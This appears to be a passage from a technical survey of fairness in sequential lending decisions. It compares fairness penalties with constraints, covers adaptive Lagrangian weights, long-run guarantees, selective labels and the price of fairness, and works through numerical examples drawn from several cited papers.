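Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of addition changes the optimal policy in some MDP. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) restates the condition: for given transitions, an added term leaves the optimal policy unchanged under every possible reward only if all policies are equally good under that term alone. A fairness penalty is meant to rank fair policies above unfair ones, so it does not meet this condition. It may still leave a particular lender's policy unchanged, for instance because λ is too small, but when it does alter behaviour, the lender is pursuing a different objective.

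Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) note in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* that the literature sometimes uses "reward shaping" for arbitrary changes to the reward. Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues (2024) use the term this way in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics*. They learn a correction to the reward that depends on the applicant's group and brings the two groups' rewards closer together. They intend the correction to change the policy, and they compare it to government regulation of banks.

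### The same target as a penalty and as a constraint

Suppose a lender can use policy P, which earns 10 a year with a gap of 0.20, or policy F, which earns 6 with no gap. A regulator limits the average gap to 0.05. If the lender uses P for a fraction p of the time and F otherwise, it earns 6 + 4p a year on average, with an average gap of 0.20p. It earns the most within the limit, 7 a year, by using P a quarter of the time.

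With a linear penalty in place of the limit, the lender maximises

6 + 4p − λ × 0.20p = 6 + (4 − 0.2λ)p.

This is a straight line in p, so the best choice is almost always at one end:

| Fairness weight λ | Best choice | Average profit | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | Always P | 10 | 0.20 |
| Exactly 20 | Any mixture | 6 to 10 | 0 to 0.20 |
| Above 20 | Always F | 6 | 0 |

No weight λ makes the lender prefer the mixture that the constraint selects to all others. At λ = 20 that mixture is optimal, but so is every other mixture, including P alone.

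The Lagrangian of the constrained problem is the profit minus λ times the excess over the limit, or 6 + 4p − λ(0.20p − 0.05). For a fixed λ, it differs from the penalised profit only by the constant 0.05λ, so the same policies maximise both. At λ = 20, it equals 7 for every mixture, which is the best profit under the constraint. Maximising it therefore gives the value of the constrained problem but doesn't identify the policy that solves it.

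A squared penalty can make the mixture optimal. The lender then maximises 6 + 4p − λ(0.20p)². For λ of at least 50, the maximum is at p = 50/λ, so λ = 200 gives p = 1/4. This works only if the lender squares the gap of the mixture. If it instead applies either P or F to everyone in each round and squares that round's gap, each round of P incurs a penalty of 0.04λ and each round of F incurs none. The total is again linear in p, and the lender switches from P to F at λ = 100.

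The squared penalty therefore needs the population's gap as an input. A lender that decides on the whole population at once can apply P to a random quarter of applicants and F to the rest, which gives a gap of 0.05 in that round. When the state describes only a single applicant, the lender can't compute the penalty without adding group averages to the state.

### Why no fixed weight may be right

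Mixtures like this one are common in constrained problems. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) cites Altman's textbook *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) for the result that optimal policies under constraints often have to randomise. A penalised problem is an ordinary MDP, so it always has a deterministic optimal policy. When only a randomised policy solves the constrained problem, no fixed weight can make that policy the only optimal one.

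The lender seldom needs much randomness. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that K limits on long-run averages in a finite MDP never require randomising in more than K states. With one such limit and the applicant's record as the state, the lender might approve or refuse outright for every record except one.

A fixed weight can still fail if the lender is not allowed to randomise between policies. Suppose the lender has a third policy, M, which earns 6.5 with a gap of 0.04. The constraint selects M. Under a linear penalty, M beats F only if λ is below 12.5 and beats P only if λ is above about 21.9, so no weight selects it. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, make the general point that a weighted sum can reach only solutions on the convex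 hull of the trade-off curve and misses any that lie inside it.

A similar jump appears in experiments. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), a simulated robot trained with a penalty weight of 1 earned reward but largely ignored the constraint. With a weight of 5, it avoided violating the constraint but never learned to earn any reward.

Even where a suitable weight exists, finding it can take many attempts. Ramirez and colleagues describe a neural network that had to do without at least half of its parameters. Finding a penalty weight that came close to this target took seven complete training runs, whereas a constrained method can do this in one. They also object that a weight obscures the decision it represents, because lowering λ can pass for routine tuning, while raising a permitted gap from 0 to 0.05 visibly relaxes a rule. Their argument applies only to non-negotiable requirements,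 and they accept penalties for preferences that an organisation is willing to trade off.

### Letting the weight change

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show how fixed weights fail, using the example of a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible at a point between them. If the robot chooses between the available moves by coin toss at every step, it spends a third of its time in each place, which is optimal. With low weights on the two regions, it spends half its time at the midpoint, so it cannot spend a third in each region. If one region has a weight above 1 and above the other's, the robot stays there forever. If both weights are exactly 1, all policies are equally good.

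Their remedy is to make the weight part of the state. During training, the system learns the best policy for every value of λ. During use, it keeps adjusting λ according to what has happened:

λ next = max{0, λ + η(gap − limit)},

where η is a step size.

With a limit of 0.05 and η = 12, each round of policy P raises λ by 1.8, and each round of policy F lowers it by 0.6. Starting from λ = 0, the lender uses P for 12 rounds, until λ reaches 21.6. It then repeats a cycle of three rounds of F, which lower λ to 19.8, and one round of P, which raises it back to 21.6. In this cycle the lender uses P exactly a quarter of the time, although no single value of λ would lead it to do so.

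As long as the weight λ stays above zero, it equals η times the total excess over the limit so far, so it serves as a memory of that excess. The lender has to keep updating it, because with λ fixed at 21.6 the lender would use F forever, and with λ fixed at 19.8 it would use P forever.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this procedure meets the limits on long-run averages with probability one. The average reward falls short of the constrained optimum by at most ηB²/2, where B is the largest possible distance between a round's gap and the limit. In the example, this bound is 12 × 0.15²/2 = 0.135 out of 7. The proof assumes that some policy keeps every long-run average gap strictly below its limit, which rules out a limit of zero on a gap that cannot be negative. The proof also assumes that the gaps the lender observes under each weight are unbiased estimates of that policy's long-run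 gap. This second assumption may fail if applicants take years to respond to a change of policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give a version that allows for such delays, provided the lender keeps each weight for long enough.

The average gap can take many rounds to approach the limit. In the example, the 12 rounds of P at the start leave the average at 0.068 after 100 rounds and 0.052 after 1,000. Each round of P also has a gap of 0.20, four times the limit.

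Another approach adds a running total of the constraint to the state. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) contrasts its method with an earlier one that sets the reward to minus infinity once the total breaks the limit, with the aim of never breaking it. The paper's method instead penalizes each round's change in a function of the total, which keeps the penalties bounded.

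### What the chosen weight guarantees

Suppose the lender fixes a λ above zero and finds the policy with the highest discounted profit minus λ times the discounted gap. No other policy can earn more with the same or a smaller total gap, because that policy would have a higher penalised total. The lender has therefore solved the constrained problem for a limit equal to its policy's total gap, which it learns only after finding the policy. Raising λ never increases the total gap, much as a higher weight moved the bank steadily towards the constrained solution in the one-round model, but the total gap can jump from above the lender's target to below it.

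A lender can cap the total gap if it knows how much more the most profitable policy earns in total than some policy with no gap. If that difference is D, the total gap under the penalised policy is at most D/λ. For P and F, D is 4 a year, so λ = 80 guarantees an average gap of no more than 0.05. But the lender then always uses F and earns 6 a year, when it could have earned 7 with an average gap still within 0.05.

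A penalty on the discounted total gap, however heavily weighted, does not limit the gap in any single round. At γ = 0.9, a gap of 50 points in the first round and none afterwards has the same discounted total as a gap of 5 points in every round forever. Both incur the same penalty, so the lender chooses whichever earns more.

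## Guarantees over the whole period, and what must be observed for them to hold

A long-run constraint sets a fixed limit, like a per-round constraint, but applies it to the whole period. Researchers have proved several guarantees of this kind, which limit different quantities and require different knowledge. Many depend on facts about people the lender refused.

### Equal benefits over time

Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, a revised version of *Fairness with Dynamics*, separate the lender's reward from the applicant's benefit. In their loan model, the benefit is 1 for an offer and 0 for a refusal. For each group, they calculate

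(1 − γ)(b₀ + γb₁ + γ²b₂ + …),

where bₜ is the group's average benefit in round t. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1, so for loans the result is a weighted average of the group's acceptance rates. Demographic parity requires the two groups' averages to differ by at most a tolerance ε. If the population never changed, this would be the ordinary one-round definition.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the lender accepts 60 per cent of both groups every year, except that for five years it accepts only 40 per cent of group A. If those are the first five years, the groups' averages differ by 8.2 percentage points. If they are years 11 to 15, the averages differ by 2.9 points. A tolerance of 5 points therefore permits the second plan but not the first. Differences in opposite directions also offset each other.

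For equal opportunity, Wen and colleagues make the same comparison among people who are qualified at the start. This group includes those who lose their qualification after a refusal, but not those who become qualified later. Under a per-round rule, by contrast, a good borrower can stop being counted if a refusal makes them poorer.

### Computing the policy

When the lender knows every transition probability and the list of possible records is finite, Wen and colleagues can find the best fair policy exactly. For each combination of record and decision, the unknown is x(s, a), the discounted share of time that applicants spend in state s and receive decision a. These shares must satisfy

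total share of state s = (1 − γ) × starting share of s + γ × share arriving in s from all states.

The lender's reward and each group's average benefit are both sums of the unknowns, each multiplied by a known number. This holds for the group averages because people do not change group, so group A's share of the population is fixed, and dividing the total benefit over A's states by that share gives A's average. The problem is therefore a linear programme, which computers solve efficiently. The solution also gives the policy. For example, if a record has a share of 0.02 with approval and 0.03 with refusal, the lender approves 40 per cent of applicants with that record.

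For larger problems, Wen and colleagues use a search method in which the computer draws many candidate policies at random, simulates each one, then draws new candidates similar to the best ones and repeats. The best candidates are those with the smallest gaps until enough candidates meet the fairness constraint, and after that they are the most profitable of those that meet it. The search can miss the most profitable fair policy. But before returning a policy, the computer checks its simulated gap against a slightly tighter limit, and with enough simulated runs, a policy that passes is fair with a probability as high as the user chooses. Halving the tolerance takes about four times as many runs.

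Both methods require the transition probabilities. If the lender doesn't know them, Wen and colleagues propose that it first decide applications by coin toss, which gives every applicant the same chance, and estimate the probabilities from the results. It then adopts the best policy for the estimated model under half the permitted tolerance. They prove that with high probability the constraint holds in every episode, including those in the coin-toss phase.

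This protects applicants while the lender learns, but the phase is very long. For five score levels, two groups, eight rounds, a tolerance of 5 points and 95 per cent confidence, the formula requires more than ten trillion applicants. Constants in such proofs are usually much larger than necessary, but a lender could not use this formula in practice to decide when to stop tossing coins.

### The loan simulation

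Wen and colleagues tested the search method on their loan model, with starting records based on FICO credit scores. White applicants formed the majority group, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants the minority group. The bank was risk-averse and had a longer repayment history for the majority. It could refuse minority applicants because it knew less about them, even if they were equally likely to repay. Each refusal also reduced an applicant's estimated chance of repaying later loans.

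They set the tolerance at 10 percentage points and compared four banks:

| Bank | Reward, demographic parity | Gap, demographic parity | Reward, equal opportunity | Gap, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores race, no fairness constraint | 10.43 | 42 points | 10.43 | 37 points |
| Constrained, but assumes that applicants never change | 10.41 | 14 points | 10.43 | 11 points |
| Constrained, and counts population feedback | 10.40 | 10 points | 10.43 | 10 points |
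| Constrained, and allows for any possible change in applicants | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 | 0 |

The last bank has to give every applicant the same chance of a loan, whatever their record, because any other policy would be unfair to some possible population. This lowers its reward by about 4 per cent.

Most of the improvement came from imposing a constraint, even when the bank ignored population feedback. That bank cut the demographic parity gap from 42 points to 14, and accounting for feedback removed only 4 more. Under equal opportunity, accounting for feedback removed 1 more point. How much feedback matters depends on how much damage a refusal does, which Wen and colleagues set by hand because they had no data on applicants over time.

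### Learning while the population responds

In Yin and colleagues' approach, the lender doesn't know at first how people respond to its decisions, and learns this while making real ones. It sets a score threshold for each group. Decisions take place in K episodes of H rounds each, and the lender tries to minimise its total loss while keeping the total disparity in an episode below a limit.

For demographic parity, the experiments measure disparity as half the squared difference in acceptance rates. A 20-point gap counts as 0.02, and two 10-point gaps together count as 0.01. Because disparity is never negative, a round that favours one group cannot cancel out a round that favours the other.

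A lender that starts without knowing the transitions cannot guarantee that it will stay within the limit from the first episode. Yin and colleagues therefore bound two totals: the extra loss compared with the best policy that meets the limit, and the amount by which disparity exceeds the limit. They add up the excess across episodes before checking whether it is positive, so an episode well within the limit can offset one that breaks it.

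Their algorithm, L-UCBFair, estimates the long-term reward and fairness of each pair of thresholds from past episodes and adds an exploration bonus to both. It divides the possible thresholds into regions, chooses a region at random with a preference for high estimates, and then picks thresholds at random within it. After each episode, the algorithm adjusts how much weight fairness gets in this choice, much as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' method changes λ.

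Yin and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, both totals grow no faster than the square root of K, apart from logarithmic factors. The average excess per episode therefore shrinks like 1/√K, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many episodes. Under the per-round bounds of Deng and colleagues, the same reduction takes a thousand times as many.

However, if an episode has 100 rounds and the model describes each population and action with ten numerical features, the bound falls below the worst possible result only after about 10 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. With one decision round a year, a single episode would take a century.

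The proof also depends on these assumptions:

- Some policy keeps disparity strictly below the limit, with room to spare.
- The rewards, the fairness measure and the probabilities of the next state are all linear in the features, and the features change smoothly with the thresholds.
- People's responses follow the same rules throughout.
- The lender observes the population's full distribution of features, qualifications and group membership.

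In the experiments, a neural network estimated the features in advance, so linearity held only approximately. The last assumption is the hardest for a lender to meet, because the lender would have to know the qualifications of people it refused.

### A deep learning agent without a guarantee

Yin and colleagues compared L-UCBFair with R-TD3, a deep learning agent that has no proven bound. In round τ of an episode of H rounds, R-TD3 minimises

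(1 − τ/H) × loss + (τ/H) × disparity,

added up over the episode. This is a fairness penalty whose weight rises over time. The agent can accept large gaps early if they lead to a population in which later gaps are small.

In one simulation, accepting more people led fewer to become qualified, and the fairness measure was the difference between two groups' qualification rates. Both agents gave up reward in the short term and brought the groups to high, similar qualification rates, with R-TD3 having the lower average loss. In another simulation, based on US census data, R-TD3 accumulated less disparity than the same agent without a penalty, but had a greater loss.

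In Deng and colleagues' experiment, the constrained policy did better than a penalty with a fixed weight. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because R-TD3 uses a changing weight and a more flexible learning method. But they show that an agent with a proven guarantee doesn't always perform better in simulation than one without.

### One fixed policy and the population it leads to

A limit on total unfairness does not determine how the population ends up. Rateike and colleagues instead look for one fixed policy under which the population settles in a fair state. In their main example, the policy maximizes the bank's profit in that state while keeping the equal opportunity gap there to at most 1 percentage point. The policy must also meet a condition that ensures their convergence theorem applies.

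In Zhang and colleagues' model, the lender kept changing its thresholds to suit the two groups, so the groups could settle at different qualification rates simply because they started differently. A fixed policy rules this out when the convergence condition holds. Under a fixed policy, people with the same features also have the same chance of a loan every year, and the lender can calculate the path to the final state before using the policy.

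A bank can also use the policy on a population with different starting scores, as long as repayment and score changes follow the same rules. Rateike and colleagues tested this with random starting populations, which all converged to the same fair state.

The same theorem shows that temporary help does not affect the final share of high scorers in a group, whereas permanent help can change it. In the example where 80 per cent of high scorers keep their score each year and 10 per cent of low scorers climb, a one-off subsidy that raises the share by 20 points leaves it 3.4 points higher after five years than it would otherwise have been, and only 0.6 points higher after ten. The share settles at one third either way. A permanent programme that doubles the rate of climbing to 20 per cent raises the final share to one half.

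The guarantee does not cover the years before the final state, and the theorem gives no date by which the population gets there. Rateike and colleagues acknowledge that their policy can be unfair on the way. It also depends on accurate probabilities. They tested this with simulated histories based on COMPAS, the data on reoffending, for 5,278 people. The target was again an equal opportunity gap of at most 1 point:

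| Source of the probabilities | Gap in the final state | Average gap over 200 rounds | Profit per person in the final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.9 points | 1.7 points | 0.0489 |
| Estimates from past data | 7.0 points | 6.5 points | 0.0486 |
| Uninformed guess, updated during use | 8.0 points | 7.7 points | 0.0425 |
| Estimates from past data, updated during use | 1.0 points | 2.5 points | 0.0486 |

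With estimates from past data alone, the final gap was seven times the target, but profit barely changed. A decision-maker that looked only at its profits would not have noticed the error, as in Creager and colleagues' experiment. Ten rounds of updates nearly removed the error. In data on reoffending, however, the outcome typically appears after two years, so ten rounds would take about twenty years.

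The lending simulation also favours borrowers. A repayment tends to raise the score and a default leaves it unchanged, so the final state does not reflect any of the harm from bad loans that Liu and colleagues describe.

### When only borrowers reveal whether they would repay

Selective labels can hide gaps in equal opportunity and in qualification rates, but not in demographic parity, which depends only on the lender's decisions. Besides their result on equal opportunity among accepted people, Valdrighi and colleagues prove that groups can have equal qualification rates among accepted people but unequal rates in the population. The same is true of accuracy parity, which requires each group to have the same share of correct decisions.

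In the one-round model, 54 per cent of group A and 80 per cent of group B would repay. A bank that lends only to people with a 90 per cent chance of repaying accepts 20 per cent of A and 70 per cent of B. Among its borrowers, 90 per cent of each group repay, so the groups look equally qualified even though their true repayment rates differ by 26 points.

Without further assumptions, the bank can infer little about the true difference from its data. It knows that 18 per cent of A took out a loan and repaid it, but none, some or all of the 80 per cent it refused might also have repaid. A's qualification rate could therefore be between 18 and 98 per cent, and B's between 63 and 93 per cent. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the corresponding single-round problem of what can be learned from such data about the trade-off between fairness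 and accuracy.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

The lender can narrow the range by filling in the missing outcomes with predictions, but the prediction errors then carry over to the gap. For qualification rates, Valdrighi and colleagues show that

measured gap = true gap + r_A e_A − r_B e_B,

where both gaps are A's rate minus B's, r is the share of the group that the lender refuses, and e is the average prediction error among those refused. Suppose the bank in the example predicts correctly for B but overestimates the repayment rate of refused people in A by 20 points. The gap then appears to be 26 − 0.8 × 20 = 10 points.

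For equal opportunity, the measured acceptance rate of good borrowers is the true rate multiplied by

1 − re/q,

where q is the group's measured qualification rate. Here an underestimate hides unfairness. The bank accepts 33 per cent of A's good borrowers and 79 per cent of B's. If it predicts that only 20 per cent of refused people in A would repay, when 45 per cent would, its measured acceptance rate for A's good borrowers rises to 53 per cent. The gap appears to be 26 points instead of 45. If it predicts that everyone it refuses would default, it appears to accept all good borrowers in both groups. Calculating equal opportunity among accepted people alone amounts to making this prediction.

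For qualification rates, the true gap is at most ω if the measured gap and the combined effect of the prediction errors are each at most ω/2. The lender can measure the gap, but it can't observe its prediction errors on the people it refused. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate those errors from people the lender accepted now or earlier. They give more weight to borrowers whose features are common among the refused and rare among the accepted, and add a margin for uncertainty. The margin shrinks as the number of accepted people grows, and widens as the accepted and the refused become less alike.

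The requirement is stricter when the lender refuses more people. Suppose ω is 5 points and both groups have the same limit on average error. If the lender refuses 80 per cent of A and 30 per cent of B, the limit must be about 2.3 points. If it refuses 20 per cent of each group, the limit can be 6.25 points. Equal opportunity requires a limit of about 1.3 points when the refusal rates are 80 and 30 per cent.

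The method also requires that everyone who might be refused had some chance of acceptance under an earlier policy. A lender that has always rejected applicants who score below a fixed cut-off does not meet this condition, because no amount of data on its borrowers shows how people below the cut-off would repay.

Valdrighi and colleagues limit the gap in every round, but the problem also affects long-run constraints and fairness penalties. If the lender overestimates A's qualification rate by 8 points every year, its average estimate over twenty years is also 8 points too high. More rounds reduce random error, but they don't reduce this error because the refusals cause it again each year.

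### Accepting people in order to learn about them

Valdrighi and colleagues propose SELLF, an algorithm that maximises long-term reward with two penalties. One applies when the measured gap exceeds ω/2. The other grows as rejected applicants become less similar to the people the lender has accepted at some point, which makes SELLF more likely to accept some applicants of every kind. SELLF also trains its predictions on reweighted data, so that they suit more than just the kinds of people it usually accepts.

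They compared it with an agent that only maximised reward and with Yu and colleagues' fairness method, in three simulations with a tolerance of 5 points. One version of Yu and colleagues' method calculated fairness among accepted people, and another could see the true outcomes of everyone. Each cell gives the average true gap and the agent's gain or loss on a starting balance of 1,000:

| Agent | Lending, equal opportunity | Bail, accuracy parity | School admission, qualification rates |
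|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward only | 38 points, +625 | 9 points, −1 | 15 points, +220 |
| Yu and colleagues, accepted people only | 37 points, +627 | 6 points, −161 | 14 points, +203 |
| Yu and colleagues, true outcomes | 5 points, +157 | 8 points, −80 | 12 points, +69 |
| SELLF | 3 points, +246 | 5 points, −9 | 12 points, +132 |

In the lending simulation, the fairness method that used data only from accepted people behaved almost exactly like the agent with no fairness aim, because its measured gap was always zero. SELLF nearly closed the gap without access to the true outcomes, but gained about 60 per cent less reward than the agent that only maximised reward. In school admission, no agent came close to meeting the 5-point tolerance. Students' qualifications depended mostly on their starting levels and on changes the agents did not control.

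SELLF's results depend on the weight of the penalty for differences between groups. In a separate test of accuracy parity, a weight of 0.1 gave the smallest true gap of the five weights tried, while 0.2 gave the largest because the agent accepted too many people. Researchers can measure the true gap in a simulation, but a lender choosing the weight would not know it.

### Testing a policy on past outcomes

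Weber and colleagues assume that the lender has records of past decisions and of how each person fared later, for example their savings rate two years after applying. Their algorithm, ELF, uses these records to test whether a new model would leave a group at least as well off as the old one did. They therefore avoid modelling how decisions affect people.

Suppose the old model approved 20 of 100 similar applicants. Two years later, those approved save 8 per cent of their income on average and those refused save 3 per cent, so the overall average is 4 per cent. A new model would approve each of them with a probability of 60 per cent. ELF multiplies the results of approved people by 0.6/0.2 = 3 and those of refused people by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The new average is

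(20 × 3 × 8 + 80 × 0.5 × 3)/100 = 6 per cent.

If the old model had approved only one person in a hundred, that person's savings would count sixty times, and the estimate would be very unreliable. If it had approved nobody, there would be no basis for an estimate.

ELF chooses a candidate model with one part of the data and tests it on the rest. The model passes only if the improvement remains after allowing for sampling error. With a margin of 1.5 points, the estimate of 6 per cent passes because 4.5 is still above 4, but with a margin of 2.5 it fails and ELF returns no model. This test keeps the probability of returning a harmful model below the chosen tolerance. An algorithm that never returned a model would also stay below it, so Weber and colleagues' other guarantee, that ELF finds a fair model given enough data, matters as well.

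Selective labels are less of a problem for the fairness test because it uses savings rather than repayment. But the lender has to follow up with the people it refused as well as its borrowers. Conditions must also stay the same between when the data is collected and when the new model is used. Weber and colleagues point out that this is a strong assumption when the outcome takes years to appear.

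ELF was tested on data about young people leaving foster care in the United States, with a tolerance of 10 per cent for each racial group. It found a model in 91 per cent of trials with 4,096 people, and none of the models it returned was unfair. Standard fairness methods always failed the requirement for Black youth. But the later outcomes were artificial. In the main experiment, they were 0.9 times the model's own prediction plus a small random amount, so a model could improve them by making more positive predictions. The experiment supports the statistics behind ELF but provides no evidence about what helps young people after foster care.

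### The guarantees compared

The table also includes the main guarantees for per-round constraints, shields and fairness penalties. Even when the probability is listed as "certain", the result depends on the knowledge in the last column being correct.

| Guarantee | What it limits | When | Probability | What the decision-maker must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, per-round constraint | Average gap per round, by a bound that shrinks with more episodes | Within each episode, after enough data | High | Past scores, decisions and repayment status, including for refused people |
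| Cano and colleagues, first shields | Gap in actual acceptance rates | End of a run of fixed length | Certain | Number of decisions and each person's group; for equal opportunity, also who was qualified |
| Fixed fairness penalty | Discounted total gap, at most D/λ | Whole period | Certain | Full MDP, and the profit D lost by closing the gap completely |
| Wen and colleagues, known transitions | Difference in discounted average benefits | Whole period | Certain | Full MDP, with a finite number of states |
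| Wen and colleagues, unknown transitions | Difference in average benefits | Every episode, including while learning | Chosen by the user | Starting population, and results of a long coin-toss phase |
| Yin and colleagues | Total disparity above the limit, by a bound that grows like √K | Over K episodes | Chosen by the user | Full state of the population in each round, and features that make the model linear |
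| Rateike and colleagues | Gap in the final state | Eventually, with no date | Certain | Repayment and transition probabilities, which must not change |
| Valdrighi and colleagues | True gap, including refused people | Each round in which the measured conditions hold | High | Outcomes of accepted people, with some past chance of acceptance for everyone who may be refused |
| Weber and colleagues | Shortfall in a group's average later outcome | When the outcome is measured, such as after two years | Chosen by the user | Past decisions, their probabilities, and later outcomes for accepted and refused people |

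## What fairness costs the decision-maker in one round and over time

A lender that follows a fairness rule usually gives up some profit, at least at first. The standard measure of this loss is the price of fairness, which Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, defined as the relative loss of efficiency under a fair allocation. They studied a central decision-maker dividing resources among several parties and measured efficiency by the sum of the parties' utilities. For a lender, the corresponding figure is

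price of fairness = 1 − (highest profit under the fairness rule)/(highest profit without it).

In the one-round example with 100 people in group A and 900 in group B, the bank earned 325 without a fairness constraint, 260 under demographic parity and 284 under equal opportunity. Demographic parity therefore reduced the bank's earnings by 20 per cent, and equal opportunity reduced them by about 13 per cent.

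### A limit on the gap in scores

Fairness can also mean that the groups' mean scores may differ by no more than a tolerance α after the decisions have taken effect. The cost of meeting such a limit depends on what a loan does for each side. The applicants in the one-round example, with repayment probability ρ, fall into these boxes:

| | Borrower's expected score rises | Borrower's expected score falls |
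|---|---|---|
| Lender expects a profit | ρ = 0.9 | Nobody |
| Lender expects a loss | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.3 |

The top right box is empty because of the assumption by Liu and colleagues that every profitable loan also raises the borrower's expected score.

Suppose the rule is that the gap between A and B must not grow. Without the rule, A's mean rises by 10.5 points and B's by 36.75. Lending to everyone in A with ρ = 0.7 costs the bank 15 and raises A's gain to 12.75, the most that A can get. To limit B's gain to the same amount, the bank must refuse about 411 of its 630 profitable borrowers there. Profit falls by 68 per cent, from 325 to 104, while A's mean rises only 2.25 points more than it would without the rule.

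In one round, the share of the decision-maker's profit lost to fairness can come arbitrarily close to 1. For example, a lender might face two groups of equal size, A and B. Everyone in B is certain to repay and would gain 10 points in score from a loan. Everyone in A has almost the same score, but lending to them would only break even on average and would hardly change their expected score. With a tolerance of half a point, the lender can serve only about 5 per cent of B and earns nothing in A, so it loses about 95 per cent of the profit it could make without the constraint.

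This can happen even when the groups are nearly identical. Suppose so many poor risks are added to both groups that 99 per cent of each group has the same score. A lender that must keep the means exactly equal, and that never makes loans it expects to lower scores, still has to give up nearly all its profit.

Both examples work only if the chance of repayment jumps from about a half to certainty between two almost equal scores. The second also requires a very small tolerance. An unconstrained lender uses the same cut-off for both groups, so if the groups differ in only 1 per cent of their members and scores run from 0 to 100, their mean scores cannot end up more than 1 point apart. A tolerance of 1 point would then cost the lender nothing. In calculations with FICO credit scores and with invented data, the cost also fell to zero once the tolerance was wide enough.

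### Investing over many rounds

Over many rounds, a lender can follow an investment policy of lending to everyone whose expected score rises, including people on whom it loses money at first. Those who keep repaying reach the top of the scale and become profitable. Two theorems give conditions under which the price of fairness then almost disappears.

In the first case, scores change after every loan, and the lender continues only with people who have never defaulted. As the number of rounds grows, the price of fairness falls to a small multiple of the default rate. In the second case, the lender makes many loans to each person before updating their score, which evens out good and bad luck, and the price falls to zero. If a repayment adds 2 points, a default subtracts 14 and there are 100 rounds, the lender must make 368 loans to each person in each round, according to the formula.

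The fairness rule costs a patient lender nothing because the lender would make the same loans without it. Its early losses are finite, while its later profits continue indefinitely. The far-sighted lender in the earlier example likewise accepted medium scorers with or without the rule.

The theorems don't discount later profits. With a discount factor of 0.2, a rule requiring the lender to accept A's medium scorers would cost the lender about 10 per cent of its discounted profit from A, however many years it kept lending.

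A simulation with 1,000,000 people and 100 steps compared four policies:

- a myopic policy
- the investment policy
- a policy that maximised profit while keeping the expected gap in mean scores within a small tolerance
- a policy that forced the expected gap to be zero at every step

The investment policy reduced the gap and earned more than the other three, although it had no fairness condition at all.

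The published settings do not seem to produce this result. A repayment adds 2 points to the borrower's score, and a default subtracts 14 in one set of values and 10 in the other. The chance of repayment rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the score goes from 0 to 100, so a loan raises the expected score only for borrowers above 87.5 points in the first set and 83.3 in the second. The groups start with mean scores of 90 and 70 and a variance of 30. The investment policy would therefore lend to most of the higher group and to fewer than 1 per cent of the lower one, and the gap between them would grow.

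With the first set of values, the myopic lender would serve everyone the investment policy serves, plus others at an expected profit, so on average it would earn at least as much. No policy could close a 20-point gap in the first step by adding 2 points at a time. The simulation probably used other values, so it is hard to know how far the result would apply to real lending.

### Why the gap closes in the theorems

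Much of the narrowing comes from the maximum score. Suppose the people who get loans start at 80 in B and at 60 in A, everyone repays, and each loan adds 2 points. After ten rounds, B has reached the maximum of 100 and A is at 80, so the gap is still 20 points. It closes over the next ten rounds only because B cannot rise any further. Without a maximum, the gap would stay at 20 points, or grow if higher scorers repaid more often. Wealth has no maximum, so two groups with equal credit scores may still differ greatly in wealth.

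The first theorem also requires very low default rates, with each repayment cutting a borrower's chance of default to a third or less of what it was. If the chance starts at 10 per cent and falls to a third with each repayment, the lender eventually drops about 14 per cent of borrowers for good. If it stayed at 10 per cent, the lender would drop 88 per cent within 20 rounds.

The starting default rate has to be far lower than that. For a 20-point gap on a 100-point scale, the constants in the proof allow about one default in 12,000 loans. A bank that loses 4 on a default and gains 1 on a repayment makes money on anyone who defaults less than one time in five. Under this assumption, everyone the policy serves is therefore profitable from the first loan. The bank has no early losses to recover, so it is unsurprising that fairness costs it little.

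Finally, the policy never lends to people whose expected score falls, and this can widen the gap. In the one-round example, a loan raises the expected score of 50 per cent of A and 90 per cent of B. Suppose these people all score 80 and the rest score 10:

| | Mean of A | Mean of B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 45 | 73 | 28 |
| After everyone who gets loans has reached 100 | 55 | 91 | 36 |

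The theorems assume that B's lead comes from the people who get loans, apparently to rule out cases like this. But the formula divides those people's total score by the size of the whole group, so B meets the condition just because a larger share of its members get loans. To guarantee a smaller gap, the theorems need a further condition, such as the same share of each group getting loans.

The tolerance is also large. To guarantee that fairness does not reduce the decision-maker's reward, the second theorem requires a tolerance at least as large as the mean score of the people who never get loans. If that mean is 40, the rule permits a gap of 40 points, twice the gap at the start of the simulation.

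### Testing a fairness weight on the population it creates

A lender often chooses its policy from past data. It can calculate the best policy for each of several fairness weights, compare the policies' profit and fairness, and pick one. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) applies this approach to German credit data. The shape of the trade-off in that study depended heavily on how the researchers defined utility and fairness and on what form of policy they allowed.

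*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, by Valdrighi and colleagues, uses a two-round model to show how such a choice can go wrong. When the bank applies the same cut-offs to the changed population, a higher fairness weight may do at least as well as a lower one on both the bank's loss and fairness, and better on one of them.

The main condition is that the bank does better later if it accepts applicants on whom it just breaks even than if it refuses them. For example, if a bank gains 1 from a repayment and loses 4 from a default, its expected profit on a first loan to an applicant with ρ = 0.8 is zero. If the applicant repays and ρ rises to 0.9, a second loan has an expected profit of 0.5. If the applicant defaults, the bank refuses the next application and loses nothing more. Accepting the applicant in the first round therefore adds an expected profit of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 in the second,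 while refusing them adds nothing.

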